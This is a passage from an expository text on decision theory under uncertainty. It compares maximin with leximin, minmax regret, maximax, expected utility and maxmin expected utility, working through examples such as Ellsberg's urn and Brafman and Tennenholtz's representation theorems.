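| Jog | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely, and the person ranks the activities by their total points over the states that are still possible. If it may snow or rain, jogging gets 8 points, walking 4 and skiing 3, so the ranking is jog, walk, ski. If all three are possible, skiing gets 13, jogging 8 and walking 5. All seven rankings in the example come out this way, and the circle comes from these comparisons:

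| Choice | Possible weather | Cost of each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| ski or jog | warm or rain | jogging when it's warm: 10; skiing in the rain: 6 |
| ski or walk | rain or snow | skiing in the rain: 4; walking in the snow: 3 |
| walk or jog | snow or warm | walking in the snow: 2; jogging when it's warm: 1 |

Jogging in warm weather loses the person 10 points if they could have gone skiing, but only 1 if they could have gone for a walk. A maximin table has to give jogging in warm weather one value and use it in both comparisons. Minmax regret doesn't help, because it measures each mistake against the best action available in that state, so each mistake again has a single size. It is reasonable to care about what one has given up, and the person ranks the activities consistently in each information set.

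A circle in the ranking itself would be more serious. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, give an example with three equally likely states and three results, which we can number from 3 for the best to 1 for the worst:

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $g$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $h$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |

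The agent prefers whichever of two options does better in more states. It therefore prefers $f$ to $g$, $g$ to $h$, and $h$ to $f$, so whichever it picks, it would rather have one of the others. Fargier and Perny looked for rules that don't require the agent to measure likelihoods and results on a common scale, and comparing options state by state is a natural way to avoid this. Brafman and Tennenholtz's theorems don't apply to this agent, because they assume that the agent can rank its actions in every information set.

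### Improvements outside the worst case

So far each value has belonged to an action in a state. Brafman and Tennenholtz also outline a version closer to Savage's theory, in which the values belong to outcomes. An option is now any assignment of outcomes to states, and the agent ranks them all. We write (1, 100) for an option that gives 1 in the first of two states and 100 in the second.

The agent's ranking must be complete and transitive, with ties allowed, and meet only one other condition. If an option's outcome in one state is replaced with a copy of its outcome in another, and the copy is no better than the outcome it replaces, the agent must be indifferent to the change. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this respect for domination, a name they also give to a different condition for agents with two actions. By their Theorem 6, an agent whose ranking meets this condition is a maximin agent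 under some ordering of the outcomes.

They leave the short proof to the reader. If we copy an option's worst outcome into the other states one at a time, the agent is indifferent to each change, so it is indifferent between the option and getting that worst outcome for certain. The agent therefore ranks options only by their worst outcomes, which is the maximin rule.

The condition almost restates the maximin rule. It makes the agent indifferent between (1, 1) and (1, 100), although almost anyone would take the second. The usual *dominance* principle also requires that choice, because under it an agent should prefer an option that is better in some state and worse in none.

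With values for actions in states, an observer can often get around this. Suppose action $a$ gives (1, 100), action $b$ gives (1, 1), and the agent picks $a$ unless it knows that it is in state 1, where it is indifferent. This table fits:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 2 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 |

The observer has given $b$'s outcome a lower value in state 2 than in state 1, even though the outcome is the same in both. This is allowed if the observer assigns values to actions in states, but not if the observer assigns them to outcomes. So whether maximin excludes someone who cares about improvements outside the worst case depends partly on how much freedom the observer has in assigning values.

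Maximin with values for outcomes also violates Savage's sure-thing principle. In the formal version that Fargier and Perny use, the principle concerns two options that have the same outcomes outside some set of states. The agent's preference between them must not depend on what those shared outcomes are. Brafman and Tennenholtz show the violation with two states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
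| $f$ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| $g$ | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| $f'$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $g'$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A maximin agent prefers $f$ to $g$ but is indifferent between $f'$ and $g'$. The two comparisons differ only in the shared outcome in state 2, which is 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Closure under unions doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the agent prefers the same option in both of the smaller sets, and here the options tie in state 2.

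Savage uses the principle to infer what an agent would prefer given some piece of information from its ranking of options alone. An observer can't do the same for a maximin agent. Brafman and Tennenholtz avoid this difficulty in their main theorems by including the agent's ranking in every information set as part of the data.

Other rules that ignore copies of states conflict with dominance too. Hurwicz proved that if an agent's ranking is transitive, respects a weak form of dominance, and doesn't depend on how states are labelled or whether one state is split into several, then only the best and worst outcomes can matter. We can illustrate Pettigrew's simplified proof by comparing (0, 0, 10) with (10, 10, 0). Each option has the same outcome in the first two states, so we can merge those states, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). These differ only in how the states are labelled, so the agent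 is indifferent between the original options. Relabelling also turns (10, 10, 0) into (0, 10, 10), so the agent is indifferent between (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10). Any option (0, x, 10) with x between 0 and 10 must rank between these two, so the middle outcome never matters.

But dominance requires the agent to prefer (0, 10, 10) to (0, 0, 10). Pettigrew concludes that these seemingly harmless conditions nearly contradict each other, and finds the exclusive focus on extremes too restrictive. Gustafsson presented a similar result as an impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule can satisfy five conditions together. In his summary of the theorem, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that maximin violates the dominance condition.

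Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, point out that with infinitely many states a maximin agent may even pick an action that is worse than another in every state. In their example, actions and states are integers, and action $a$ pays $\arctan(a-s)$ in state $s$. Action 2 always pays more than action 1, but as $s$ grows, both payoffs approach $-\pi/2$ without reaching it, so the two actions are equally good under maximin. Mosquera and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since a cautious agent is trying to avoid disaster, not find the best action. That is a fair description of caution, but it doesn't explain why a cautious agent would turn down an improvement that carries no extra risk, such as (1, 100) instead of (1, 1).

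### Breaking the ties

The obvious repair is *leximin*, which compares the second-worst outcomes when the worst tie, then the third-worst if those tie too, and so on. It prefers (1, 100) to (1, 1), and $f'$ to $g'$. Maskin shows that leximin satisfies dominance and that states in which all the options tie do not affect its ranking.

However, a leximin agent's choice can change when a state is duplicated. Suppose the options are (0, 10) and (5, 0). The worst outcomes tie at 0 and the next worst are 10 and 5, so leximin picks the first option. If state 1 is split into two identical states, the options become (0, 0, 10) and (5, 5, 0). The worst outcomes still tie, but the next worst are now 0 and 5, so leximin picks the second option. A leximin agent can therefore violate closure under unions, as the commuter did.

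Leximin is not continuous either, meaning that a preference can hold as a payoff approaches some value and then reverse when the payoff reaches it. A leximin agent prefers any sure amount above 1, even 1.000001, to (1, 100), but prefers (1, 100) to a sure 1.

In *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, Barberà and Jackson (1988) compare leximin with another way of breaking ties. Under the *protective criterion*, the agent sets aside every state in which two options have the same outcome and applies maximin to the rest. With (1, 100) and (1, 1), only the second state is left to compare, so the agent prefers (1, 100), as it would under leximin. Adding copies of a state doesn't change the agent's choice, because it either sets aside the state and all its copies or keeps them all.

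Under the protective criterion, indifference is not transitive. Take the options (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The criterion treats (1, 0) as equal to each of the others, because the outcomes differ in both states and the worst outcome is always 0. But it ranks (0, 2) above (0, 1), because those two differ only in the second state. Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, require only strict preference to be transitive. They find that only three rules then satisfy column duplication, a strong form of dominance, Savage's independence condition and insensitivity to the scale of the values: the protective criterion, its optimistic mirror image, and a combination of the two.

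| Rule | Ignores copies of states | Satisfies dominance | Transitive indifference | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hurwicz | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Maximin | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Leximin | no | yes | yes | no |
| Protective | yes | yes | no | no |

### A sure 1 against a likely 1000

The standard objection to maximin is that some of the choices it requires seem far too cautious. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss an example with 100 states, where one action pays 1 in every state and the other pays 1000 in 99 states and 0 in the last. Maximin requires the action that always pays 1. Schwarz gives a more extreme example, a bet in which you lose a penny if a bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green ink, and otherwise win a million pounds. Maximin requires you to refuse the bet, and Schwarz calls maximin a terrible rule.

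Brafman and Tennenholtz agree that maximin may not make much sense if the numbers are dollars. If the numbers are instead values ascribed to a maximin agent, they reply, as they do to other textbook examples, that only the order of the values matters, so a 2 could replace the 1000.

We can test the reply on someone who takes the gamble, as most people would. Suppose they also take it whenever they have narrowed the states down to one that pays 1000 and the one that pays 0. A maximin table fits if the observer makes missing out on the 1000 the worst result:

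| | Each of the 99 winning states | The losing state |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gamble | 2 | 1 |

The example doesn't count against maximin as a description, because a maximin model can fit either choice, but only if values are assigned to actions in states. If values are assigned to amounts of money, and the person prefers more money to less, the gamble has the lower worst outcome, so no maximin model fits a person who chooses it.

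Even with the freer kind of table, the model fails if the person's choice depends on how many losing states there are. Suppose the gamble pays 3 in one winning state and 0 in any losing state, the alternative is still a sure 1, and all the states are equally likely. Someone who goes by the average payoff takes the gamble when there is one losing state, where it is worth 1.5, and refuses it when there are three, where it is worth 0.75. Closure under unions requires them to take it in both cases. This is a better objection than the original because no choice of values can remove it.

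Another defence, suggested by the tetrahedron case, is that a sensible person ignores such a remote possibility. When values are assigned to actions in states, applying maximin only to the most plausible states doesn't let it describe any more choices, because ordinary maximin can produce the same choices with a suitable table of values. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that it does describe more choices when values are assigned to outcomes. Ordinary maximin is then indifferent to swapping an option's outcomes between states, while an agent that considers some states more plausible than others may care which state has the bad outcome.

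They suggest detecting ignored states from choices such as (0, 2) over (0, 1). Ordinary maximin ranks these equally, so an agent that prefers the first must consider state 2 more plausible and be ignoring state 1. This inference assumes that the agent applies maximin to the plausible states, since a leximin agent would make the same choice while taking both states seriously. To tell the two agents apart, the observer can swap the payoffs between states and offer (2, 0) and (1, 0). The leximin agent still prefers (2, 0), but the agent that ignores state 1 is indifferent.

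## Other models that fit the same choices

An agent whose choices fit a maximin table perfectly may still be following some other rule. This is easy to overlook, because the well-known rules often disagree when someone supplies the values in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz give a table from which four rules each pick a different action:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
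| $a_1$ | 60 | 10 | minmax regret |
| $a_2$ | 40 | 20 | competitive ratio |
| $a_3$ | 30 | 21 | maximin |
| $a_4$ | 70 | 1 | maximax |

An observer who knew these numbers, and that the agent followed one of the four rules, could identify the rule from a single choice. An observer who sees only the choices must also assume the numbers, and can assume different ones for each rule. So even if maximin reproduces every choice, the agent may not be thinking about worst cases.

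### Regret and competitive ratio

Minmax regret judges an action by its largest *regret*, or shortfall from the best action in the same state:

$$R(a,s) = \max_{a'} u(a',s) - u(a,s).$$

In the table, the regrets of $a_1$ are 10 and 11, while every other action has a regret of at least 20 in one state. *Competitive ratio* divides the best value by the action's value instead of subtracting. Computer scientists use it to judge online algorithms, which must act before seeing all their input. This criterion picks $a_2$, which always achieves at least four-sevenths of the best value available.

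Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that if a policy has a maximin table, a minmax regret table or a competitive ratio table, it has all three. They remark that this is not hard to show, but that nobody had noticed it before.

Changing the sign of every regret turns a minimax regret model into a maximin model, since an agent that minimizes its largest regret also maximizes its lowest negated regret. Converting a maximin model into a regret model takes more than changing signs, because the best action in each state must have a regret of zero, which a sign change alone doesn't guarantee.

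Suppose the agent's rankings are strict. Pick a number $C$ above every entry in its maximin table, and call $C - u(a,s)$ the loss from action $a$ in state $s$. Maximin then prefers the action with the smaller largest loss. Now change the loss of the best action in each state to zero. This alters no choice. Suppose the agent prefers $a$ to $b$ in some information set, and let $t$ be a state in that set where $b$ has its largest loss. That loss is greater than any loss of $a$ in the set, so $a$ does better than $b$ in $t$. Therefore $b$ is not the best action in $t$, and its loss there stays the same. None of $a$'s losses has risen, so the agent still prefers $a$. Every state now has an action with zero loss, so the new losses are the regrets for the value function we get by subtracting them from $C$.

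The second table for the sweater policy shows why the values have to change. It gave the sweater 4, 3 and 0 in cold, mild and hot weather, and going without it 2, 4 and 1. With these values, wearing the sweater in the heat has a regret of only 1, and going without it in the cold has a regret of 2. An agent that minimizes regret would therefore wear the sweater when it may be cold or hot, but the person leaves it at home. If we take $C = 5$ and change the best action's loss to zero, we get these regrets instead:

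| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| No sweater | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Minmax regret now reproduces all seven choices. We can make a competitive ratio table by raising 2 to the power of each value in the regret model. A difference of 3 then becomes a ratio of 8, and larger differences become larger ratios.

The sceptic can point out that regret sometimes describes an agent's choices more naturally than maximin does. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, Alex would eat an unmarked chocolate bar if there were any chance that it was Swiss, because he "dreads the possibility of not eating Swiss chocolate". That sounds more like a fear of missing out on Swiss chocolate than a fear of eating bad chocolate.

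The equivalence does depend on a detail of the set-up: Brafman and Tennenholtz measure regret against all the original actions, including any that have become unavailable. An agent that really feels regret might stop comparing itself with an action it can no longer take:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret | Largest regret without $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| $b$ | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
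| $c$ | 8 | 9 | 2 | |

This agent ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ third, but chooses $a$ if someone removes $c$. A maximin agent could not do this, because removing an action doesn't affect the worst value of any other. An observer who can remove actions can therefore detect some regret-minimizing agents from their choices alone.

### An optimist with the same habits

Maximax, the best-case rule, seems to be the opposite of maximin. With two actions, however, the two rules fit exactly the same policies. To turn a maximin table into a maximax table, swap the two rows and subtract every entry from a constant. Writing $v$ for the new values,

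$$v(a,s) = C - u(b,s), \qquad v(b,s) = C - u(a,s).$$

Over an information set, the best new value of $a$ is $C$ minus the worst old value of $b$, and the best new value of $b$ is $C$ minus the worst old value of $a$. So $a$ has the higher best value in the new table exactly when it had the higher worst value in the old one. The same step preserves ties, and it also turns a maximax table back into a maximin table.

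For the original sweater table, with $C = 3$, this gives:

| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No sweater | 0 | 1 | 3 |

When it may be cold or hot, the best value is 2 with the sweater and 3 without, so the person leaves it at home. When it may be cold or mild, the best value is 2 with the sweater and 1 without, so they wear it. Comparing best values also correctly predicts the other five choices.

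In the maximin model, the person leaves the sweater at home because wearing it in the heat would be the worst outcome, while in the maximax model it is because being without it in the heat would be the best. In both models, heat is the most decisive of the three kinds of weather, and with two actions that is enough to determine the choice. We therefore can't infer from these choices whether the person is a pessimist or an optimist.

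With three actions, some choices fit maximin but not maximax. In the maximin table for the first person in the skiing example, the worst values when it may snow or rain are 3 for jogging, 2 for walking and 1 for skiing, so the person goes jogging. Jogging is a compromise, since skiing is better in the snow and walking is better in the rain. An optimist, who follows maximax, never picks a compromise like this. The action that maximax picks has the highest entry across all the possible states, so it must be the best action in the state where that entry occurs. A single choice of a compromise therefore rules out every maximax table. Similarly, a maximin agent never ranks an action last unless it is the worst action in some possible state, although an optimist can.

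### Expected utility with steep penalties

Expected utility can also imitate maximin, for any number of actions. Suppose a maximin table has integer entries $u(a,s)$ and there are $n$ states. Treat the states as equally likely, choose a number $K$ greater than $n$, and replace each entry by the utility

$$-K^{-u(a,s)}.$$

A higher entry still means a higher utility, but each step down the scale is now $K$ times as bad as the one before. So one very bad result can outweigh slightly less bad results in all the other states combined.

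To prove that this reproduces every strict preference, suppose that the worst value of $a$ over an information set $I$ is $p$ and the worst value of $b$ is $q$, with $p > q$. Because the entries are integers, $p$ is at least $q + 1$. There are at most $n$ states in $I$, so

$$\sum_{s \in I} -K^{-u(a,s)} \;\ge\; -nK^{-p} \;\ge\; -\frac{n}{K}K^{-q} \;>\; -K^{-q} \;\ge\; \sum_{s \in I} -K^{-u(b,s)}.$$

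The last step holds because the sum for $b$ includes $-K^{-q}$ and all its other terms are negative. Dividing both sums by the number of states in $I$ gives the expected utilities, so the agent prefers $a$.

In the sweater example we can take $K = 4$ and multiply everything by 64 to remove the fractions:

| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | −1 | −4 | −64 |
| No sweater | −16 | −1 | −1 |

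With no information about the weather, the totals are −69 with the sweater and −18 without, so the person leaves it at home.

An observer can also replace the equal probabilities with any others above zero. Because the utilities may depend on the state, dividing each state's utilities by its new probability leaves every choice the same. So the observer can't tell from the choices how likely the agent thinks each state is.

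The imitator is an extremely risk-averse agent, and greater risk aversion generally makes more behaviour compatible with expected utility. In *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) find that higher risk aversion expands the set of justifiable actions, meaning actions that are best under some belief about the probabilities.

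This method doesn't reproduce ties. If two actions have the same worst value, maximin is indifferent, but the imitator ranks them as leximin would. Some ties don't fit any expected utility model. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two actions in state 1, and also when the state may be 1 or 2, but prefers one of them in state 2. A maximin agent does this if both actions are equally disastrous in state 1. For an expected utility agent, state 1 would favor neither action, so the preference in state 2 would persist when both states are possible. This could be a useful test, but indifference is hard to observe because an indifferent agent still has to choose an action.

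Maximin can't fit every expected utility agent. For example, no maximin table fits the commuter who added up the advantages of cycling. Among agents with strict rankings, then, maximin fits only some of those that expected utility fits. The sceptic is right that a maximin fit can't rule out expected utility, but maximin was the riskier hypothesis because more patterns of choice would have contradicted it.

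### Plausibility rankings

When the observer is free to choose the values, applying maximin only to the most plausible states describes no policies that ordinary maximin can't, because raising the values in the less plausible states has the same effect. If the original values run from 0 to $n$ and the ranks are numbered from 0 for the most plausible, adding $n$ times a state's rank to each of its values is enough. Brafman and Tennenholtz add that a plausibility ranking doesn't let minmax regret or competitive ratio describe any new policies either.

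The ranking has to make every pair of states comparable, if only as equally plausible. Suppose state 1 is more plausible than state 2, but the agent can't compare either of them with state 3:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| $b$ | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The agent chooses $a$ in state 1. It also chooses $a$ when the state may be 2 or 3, because the worst value of $a$ is then 1 and the worst value of $b$ is 0. When all three states are possible, it ignores state 2, because state 1 is more plausible, and chooses $b$, whose worst value in states 1 and 3 is 2. These choices break closure under unions, so no ordinary maximin table fits them.

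### A rule that can represent almost any other

Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, show how far this kind of imitation can go. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each utility by its probability and adds up the results. Their *generalized expected utility* keeps this form but lets the observer decide what counts as a likelihood, a utility, multiplication and addition. The value of an option $a$ is

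$$\bigoplus_x \mathrm{Pl}(\text{the states in which } a \text{ gives utility } x) \otimes x,$$

where $\mathrm{Pl}$ measures plausibility, $\otimes$ replaces multiplication and $\oplus$ replaces addition.

The formula gives maximin when every nonempty set of states has a plausibility of 1, "adding" two numbers means taking the smaller one, and "multiplying" a utility by 1 leaves it unchanged. The "sum" is then the option's worst utility. With other settings, the formula gives minmax regret or maxmin expected utility.

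Chu and Halpern proved in earlier work that every preference relation over options can be represented as maximizing generalized expected utility. So if we know only that an agent maximizes generalized expected utility, we know nothing about its behaviour. This result gives the sceptic little support, because a model that fits every preference relation is hardly a serious rival to the maximin model.

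The newer theorem is about decision rules. A rule takes an agent's utilities, and its beliefs if the rule uses them, and returns a ranking of the options. Chu and Halpern count one rule as representing another only if it gives the same rankings from the same utilities and beliefs. They prove that generalized expected utility can represent a rule in this sense exactly when the rule meets two conditions:

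- It respects utility, meaning that it ranks options with the same utility in every state by that utility.
- It is uniform, meaning that it treats options alike if they have the same description. For a rule without beliefs, the description is the option's utility in each state. For a rule with beliefs, it is the plausibility of each utility the option can yield.

Choquet expected utility, a rule for beliefs that don't add up like probabilities, isn't uniform. It starts with an option's lowest utility and adds each further step up, weighted by the agent's belief that it will get at least that much. Suppose one option gives 1, 2 and 3 in three states, another gives 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is certain that the state is one of the first two but has zero belief in either one alone. The agent then has zero belief in each single result under either option, so the two options have the same description.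 But the rule values the first at 1 and the second at 2, because only the second guarantees at least 2 in the first two states. If the representation has to preserve only the order of utilities and beliefs, the only remaining condition is that the rule ranks options with a single certain consequence by its utility, and Choquet expected utility meets that condition.

Minmax regret can reproduce maximin's choices, but only after the observer changes the values, so it does not represent maximin by the stricter standard.

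### When the agent can toss a coin

A different argument concerns agents who dislike *ambiguity*, meaning they prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another holds 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. An agent can bet on white, green or yellow. An expected utility agent never bets on white, because whatever it believes about the second urn, it gives at least one of green and yellow a chance of 50% or more. A cautious agent may bet on white, since 49% is better than a chance that could be close to zero.

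In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out a way to avoid the ambiguity: toss a fair coin, and bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If a proportion $g$ of the balls is green, the chance of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}g + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-g) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which beats the bet on white for every $g$. A cautious agent should therefore prefer the coin to white. But so would an expected utility agent, and if it thought green and yellow equally likely, the coin would be among its best options. The choice no longer shows which kind of agent it is.

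Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that someone who follows Wald's approach to statistical decisions may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but always chooses as if maximizing it, even when using Wald's own minmax rule. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, explain the logic. Suppose there are finitely many states and the agent evaluates lotteries with known odds by their expected utility. If an option is not best under any prior, some random mixture of the other options is better in every state. An agent that can choose that mixture, and never picks an option that another available option beats in every state, won't pick the original option. Kuzmics (2012), in *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty*, concludes that no common experimental design can then test anything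 beyond the assumption about lotteries with known odds.

The agent must also be able to commit to the result of the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent is left with an ambiguous bet on green, and a cautious agent would rather switch to white or toss again. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested whether this commitment matters. Participants watched two short videos about the coin strategy before making one choice. When they had to imagine the coin toss themselves, 35 of 60 bet on white. When the experimenters offered the coin as a fourth bet and carried it out for them, only 13 of 56 (23%) did. Those 13 choices fit neither expected utility nor the standard models of ambiguity aversion. The other 77% fit both, so they couldn't distinguish between the two.

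Experimenters can also provide a hedge by accident when they ask for several choices and pay for one at random, as they often do. *Randomize at your own Risk* points out that a participant who bets on an ambiguous event in one question and against it in another has an even chance of winning whether or not the event occurs. This hides ambiguity aversion only if participants treat the questions as one combined gamble, and there are signs that some don't.

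Even without randomizing, an agent that commits in advance may be indistinguishable from an expected utility maximizer. In an example adapted from Greinecker and Kuzmics, an asset will be worth either \$0 or \$2, and a risk-neutral trader can buy or sell one unit. The trader thinks the chance of \$2 is between a quarter and three-quarters, and judges each trade by its lowest expected profit. After seeing a price between \$0.50 and \$1.50, this trader stays out of the market, whereas an expected utility trader would be willing to stay out at only one price.

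Now suppose the trader has to give instructions before seeing the price, which is equally likely to be anywhere from \$0 to \$2 and carries no information about the asset. Whether the asset is worth \$0 or \$2, buying below \$1 and selling above it earns 12.5 cents more on average than staying out between \$0.50 and \$1.50. The trader should therefore give the same instructions as an expected utility trader with a belief of one half. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version for *limit orders*, which are instructions to trade at certain prices. If an ambiguity-averse trader would place an order, an expected utility trader with the same attitude to risk could place it too.

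These results don't carry over directly to Brafman and Tennenholtz's agent. It chooses after learning its information set, like the trader who has already seen the price. Its values are also only ranked, so a coin toss has no average value. For agents that can make binding plans and that evaluate known odds by expected utility, though, the sceptic has a strong case.

### What can separate the rivals

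Brafman and Tennenholtz can accept all of this, because they claim only that a maximin agent with a certain table would make the same choices. The economist Nehring (2016) similarly describes the purpose of representation theorems in general as "a mathematically compact and convenient redescription" of behaviour, not an explanation. On this view, several redescriptions can be correct at once, and an observer can use whichever is most convenient.

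Maximin can describe some policies with smaller numbers than expected utility needs. Take two actions and twenty states, listed from the most decisive to the least, and suppose the right action alternates down the list. A maximin table for this policy needs no number above 20. Under expected utility, the agent adds up advantages, so each state's advantage has to exceed the combined advantages of all the later states that favour the other action. The smallest whole numbers that work, starting from the bottom of the list, are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it, and the largest is 10,946. The expected utility table is still far shorter than a list of a million choices, so saving space is only a mild reason to prefer maximin.

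Explaining why the agent chooses as it does requires evidence, beyond the choices themselves, about how it values the results. A ranking of the results can be enough to rule out optimism. If the person in the sweater example finds it equally pleasant to be properly dressed in any weather, maximax would make them indifferent between taking the sweater and leaving it when it may be cold or hot. They always leave it at home in that case, so the optimistic model fails.

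A ranking of the results can't rule out expected utility in the same way, because the steep utilities preserve that ranking. The observer would need to know how much worse one result is than another. Suppose Alex's choices between gambles with known odds show that missing a Swiss bar is only twice as bad for him as eating any other bar. If he thought all six countries equally likely, he would maximize expected utility by leaving the unmarked bar, because a five-in-six chance of eating a bad bar outweighs a one-in-six chance of missing a Swiss one. Eating it would then be evidence against the expected utility model, unless he had reason to think the bar was probably Swiss.

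## Worst-case reasoning over probabilities: maxmin expected utility

Maxmin expected utility takes the worst case over priors instead of states. If $C$ is the agent's set of priors, the value of an act $f$ is its lowest expected utility:

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\ \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

This is ordinary expected utility if $C$ contains only one prior, and plain maximin with values for outcomes if $C$ contains every possible prior. The second case holds because an option's expected utility can't be lower than its worst utility, and the prior that puts probability 1 on the worst state gives exactly that utility. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) applies the same argument to a set of financial shocks to show that guarding against every probability distribution over the shocks is the same problem as guarding against each shock separately.

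Intermediate sets of probabilities can answer the standard objection to maximin. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure utility of 1 and a gamble that gives a utility of 1000 in 99 states and 0 in the last. If the agent is sure only that the losing state has a probability of at most 10%, the gamble's lowest expected utility is 900, so the agent takes the gamble.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for using a set of priors comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on one or more colours pays \$100 if a ball drawn from the urn is one of those colours. The agent makes two choices, one between a bet on red and a bet on black, and the other between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

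Most people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that experimenters have confirmed this pattern. The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion. Red wins with a probability of exactly 1/3 and "black or yellow" with 2/3, while the chances of the other two bets depend on the unknown mix of black and yellow. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) tests single and multiple priors on people's portfolio choices.

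No single prior fits these choices. All the bets have the same prize, so an expected utility agent simply picks the likelier win. Choosing red over black means that

$$p(\text{red}) > p(\text{black}),$$

and choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means that

$$p(\text{black})+p(\text{yellow}) > p(\text{red})+p(\text{yellow}).$$

Yellow cancels out of the second inequality, which leaves the opposite of the first.

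Now suppose that the agent's priors all give red a probability of 1/3, but give black anything from 2/9 to 4/9, which corresponds to between 20 and 40 black balls. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, the value of a bet is its lowest probability of winning:

| Bet | Probability of winning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| Black | 2/9 to 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Red or yellow | 5/9 to 7/9 | 5/9 |
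| Black or yellow | 6/9 | 6/9 |

The model predicts both of the usual choices. The agent evaluates a bet on black as if there were 20 black balls and a bet on "red or yellow" as if there were 40 black balls, while an agent with one prior has to use the same number for both bets.

Any range that starts below 1/3 and ends above it gives the same two choices as the range from 2/9 to 4/9. Machina and Siniscalchi use the widest, from 0 to 2/3. Black is then worth 0, and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3, the same as red alone, even though it also wins on yellow. Plain maximin had the same problem with (1, 1) and (1, 100). The problem doesn't arise if every prior gives every state positive probability, as in the table.

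An agent who follows plain maximin with values for amounts of money is indifferent between all four bets, since each can lose. If the observer instead assigns a value to each action in each state, maximin fits the usual choices, but it would fit any others equally well. This is because the agent chooses in only one information set, so the observer can give each bet whatever worst value is needed.

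### The axioms

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, published 1989) gives conditions on an agent's preferences under which this model fits. Its acts are richer than Savage's because in each state an act yields a lottery with known odds, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. Acts can therefore be mixed. In every state, the mixture $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g$ yields the result of $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and the result of $g$ with probability $1-\alpha$. A *constant act* yields the same lottery in every state.

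In the table, $f \succsim g$ means that the agent considers $f$ at least as good as $g$, and $f \sim g$ means that the agent is indifferent between them. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | $f\succsim g$ or $g\succsim f$; if $f\succsim g$ and $g\succsim h$, then $f\succsim h$ | The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive. |
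| Certainty independence | $f\succ g$ exactly when $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)h\succ\alpha g+(1-\alpha)h$, for constant $h$ | Mixing two acts with the same constant act doesn't change which one is better. |
| Continuity | If $f\succ g\succ h$, then $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)h\succ g\succ\beta f+(1-\beta)h$ for some $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | No act is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. |
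| Monotonicity | If $f(s)\succsim g(s)$ in every state $s$, then $f\succsim g$ | An act that gives at least as good a result in every state is at least as good. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If $f\sim g$, then $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g\succsim f$ | Mixing two equally good acts never makes things worse. |
| Non-degeneracy | $f\succ g$ for some $f$ and $g$ | The agent isn't indifferent to everything. |

Expected utility has a stronger independence axiom, in which $h$ may be any act. The agent who considers 20 to 40 black balls possible violates it. This agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black. Mixing each bet half and half with a bet on yellow gives Ellsberg's second pair of bets, with every chance of winning cut in half. The mixture of red and yellow gives a half chance of the prize if the ball is red or yellow, so it is worth half of 5/9, or 5/18. The mixture of black and yellow is worth half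 of 6/9, or 6/18, so the agent prefers it to the mixture of red and yellow, reversing the original preference.

The preference reverses because yellow hedges black but not red. Black and yellow are worth 2/9 each, but their mixture is worth 3/9 because its chance of winning doesn't depend on the unknown proportions. Raiffa's coin toss hedges in the same way, except that the toss comes before the draw. A constant act can't hedge anything, so an agent that dislikes ambiguity can still satisfy certainty independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler also argue that people find it easier to picture a mixture with a constant act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

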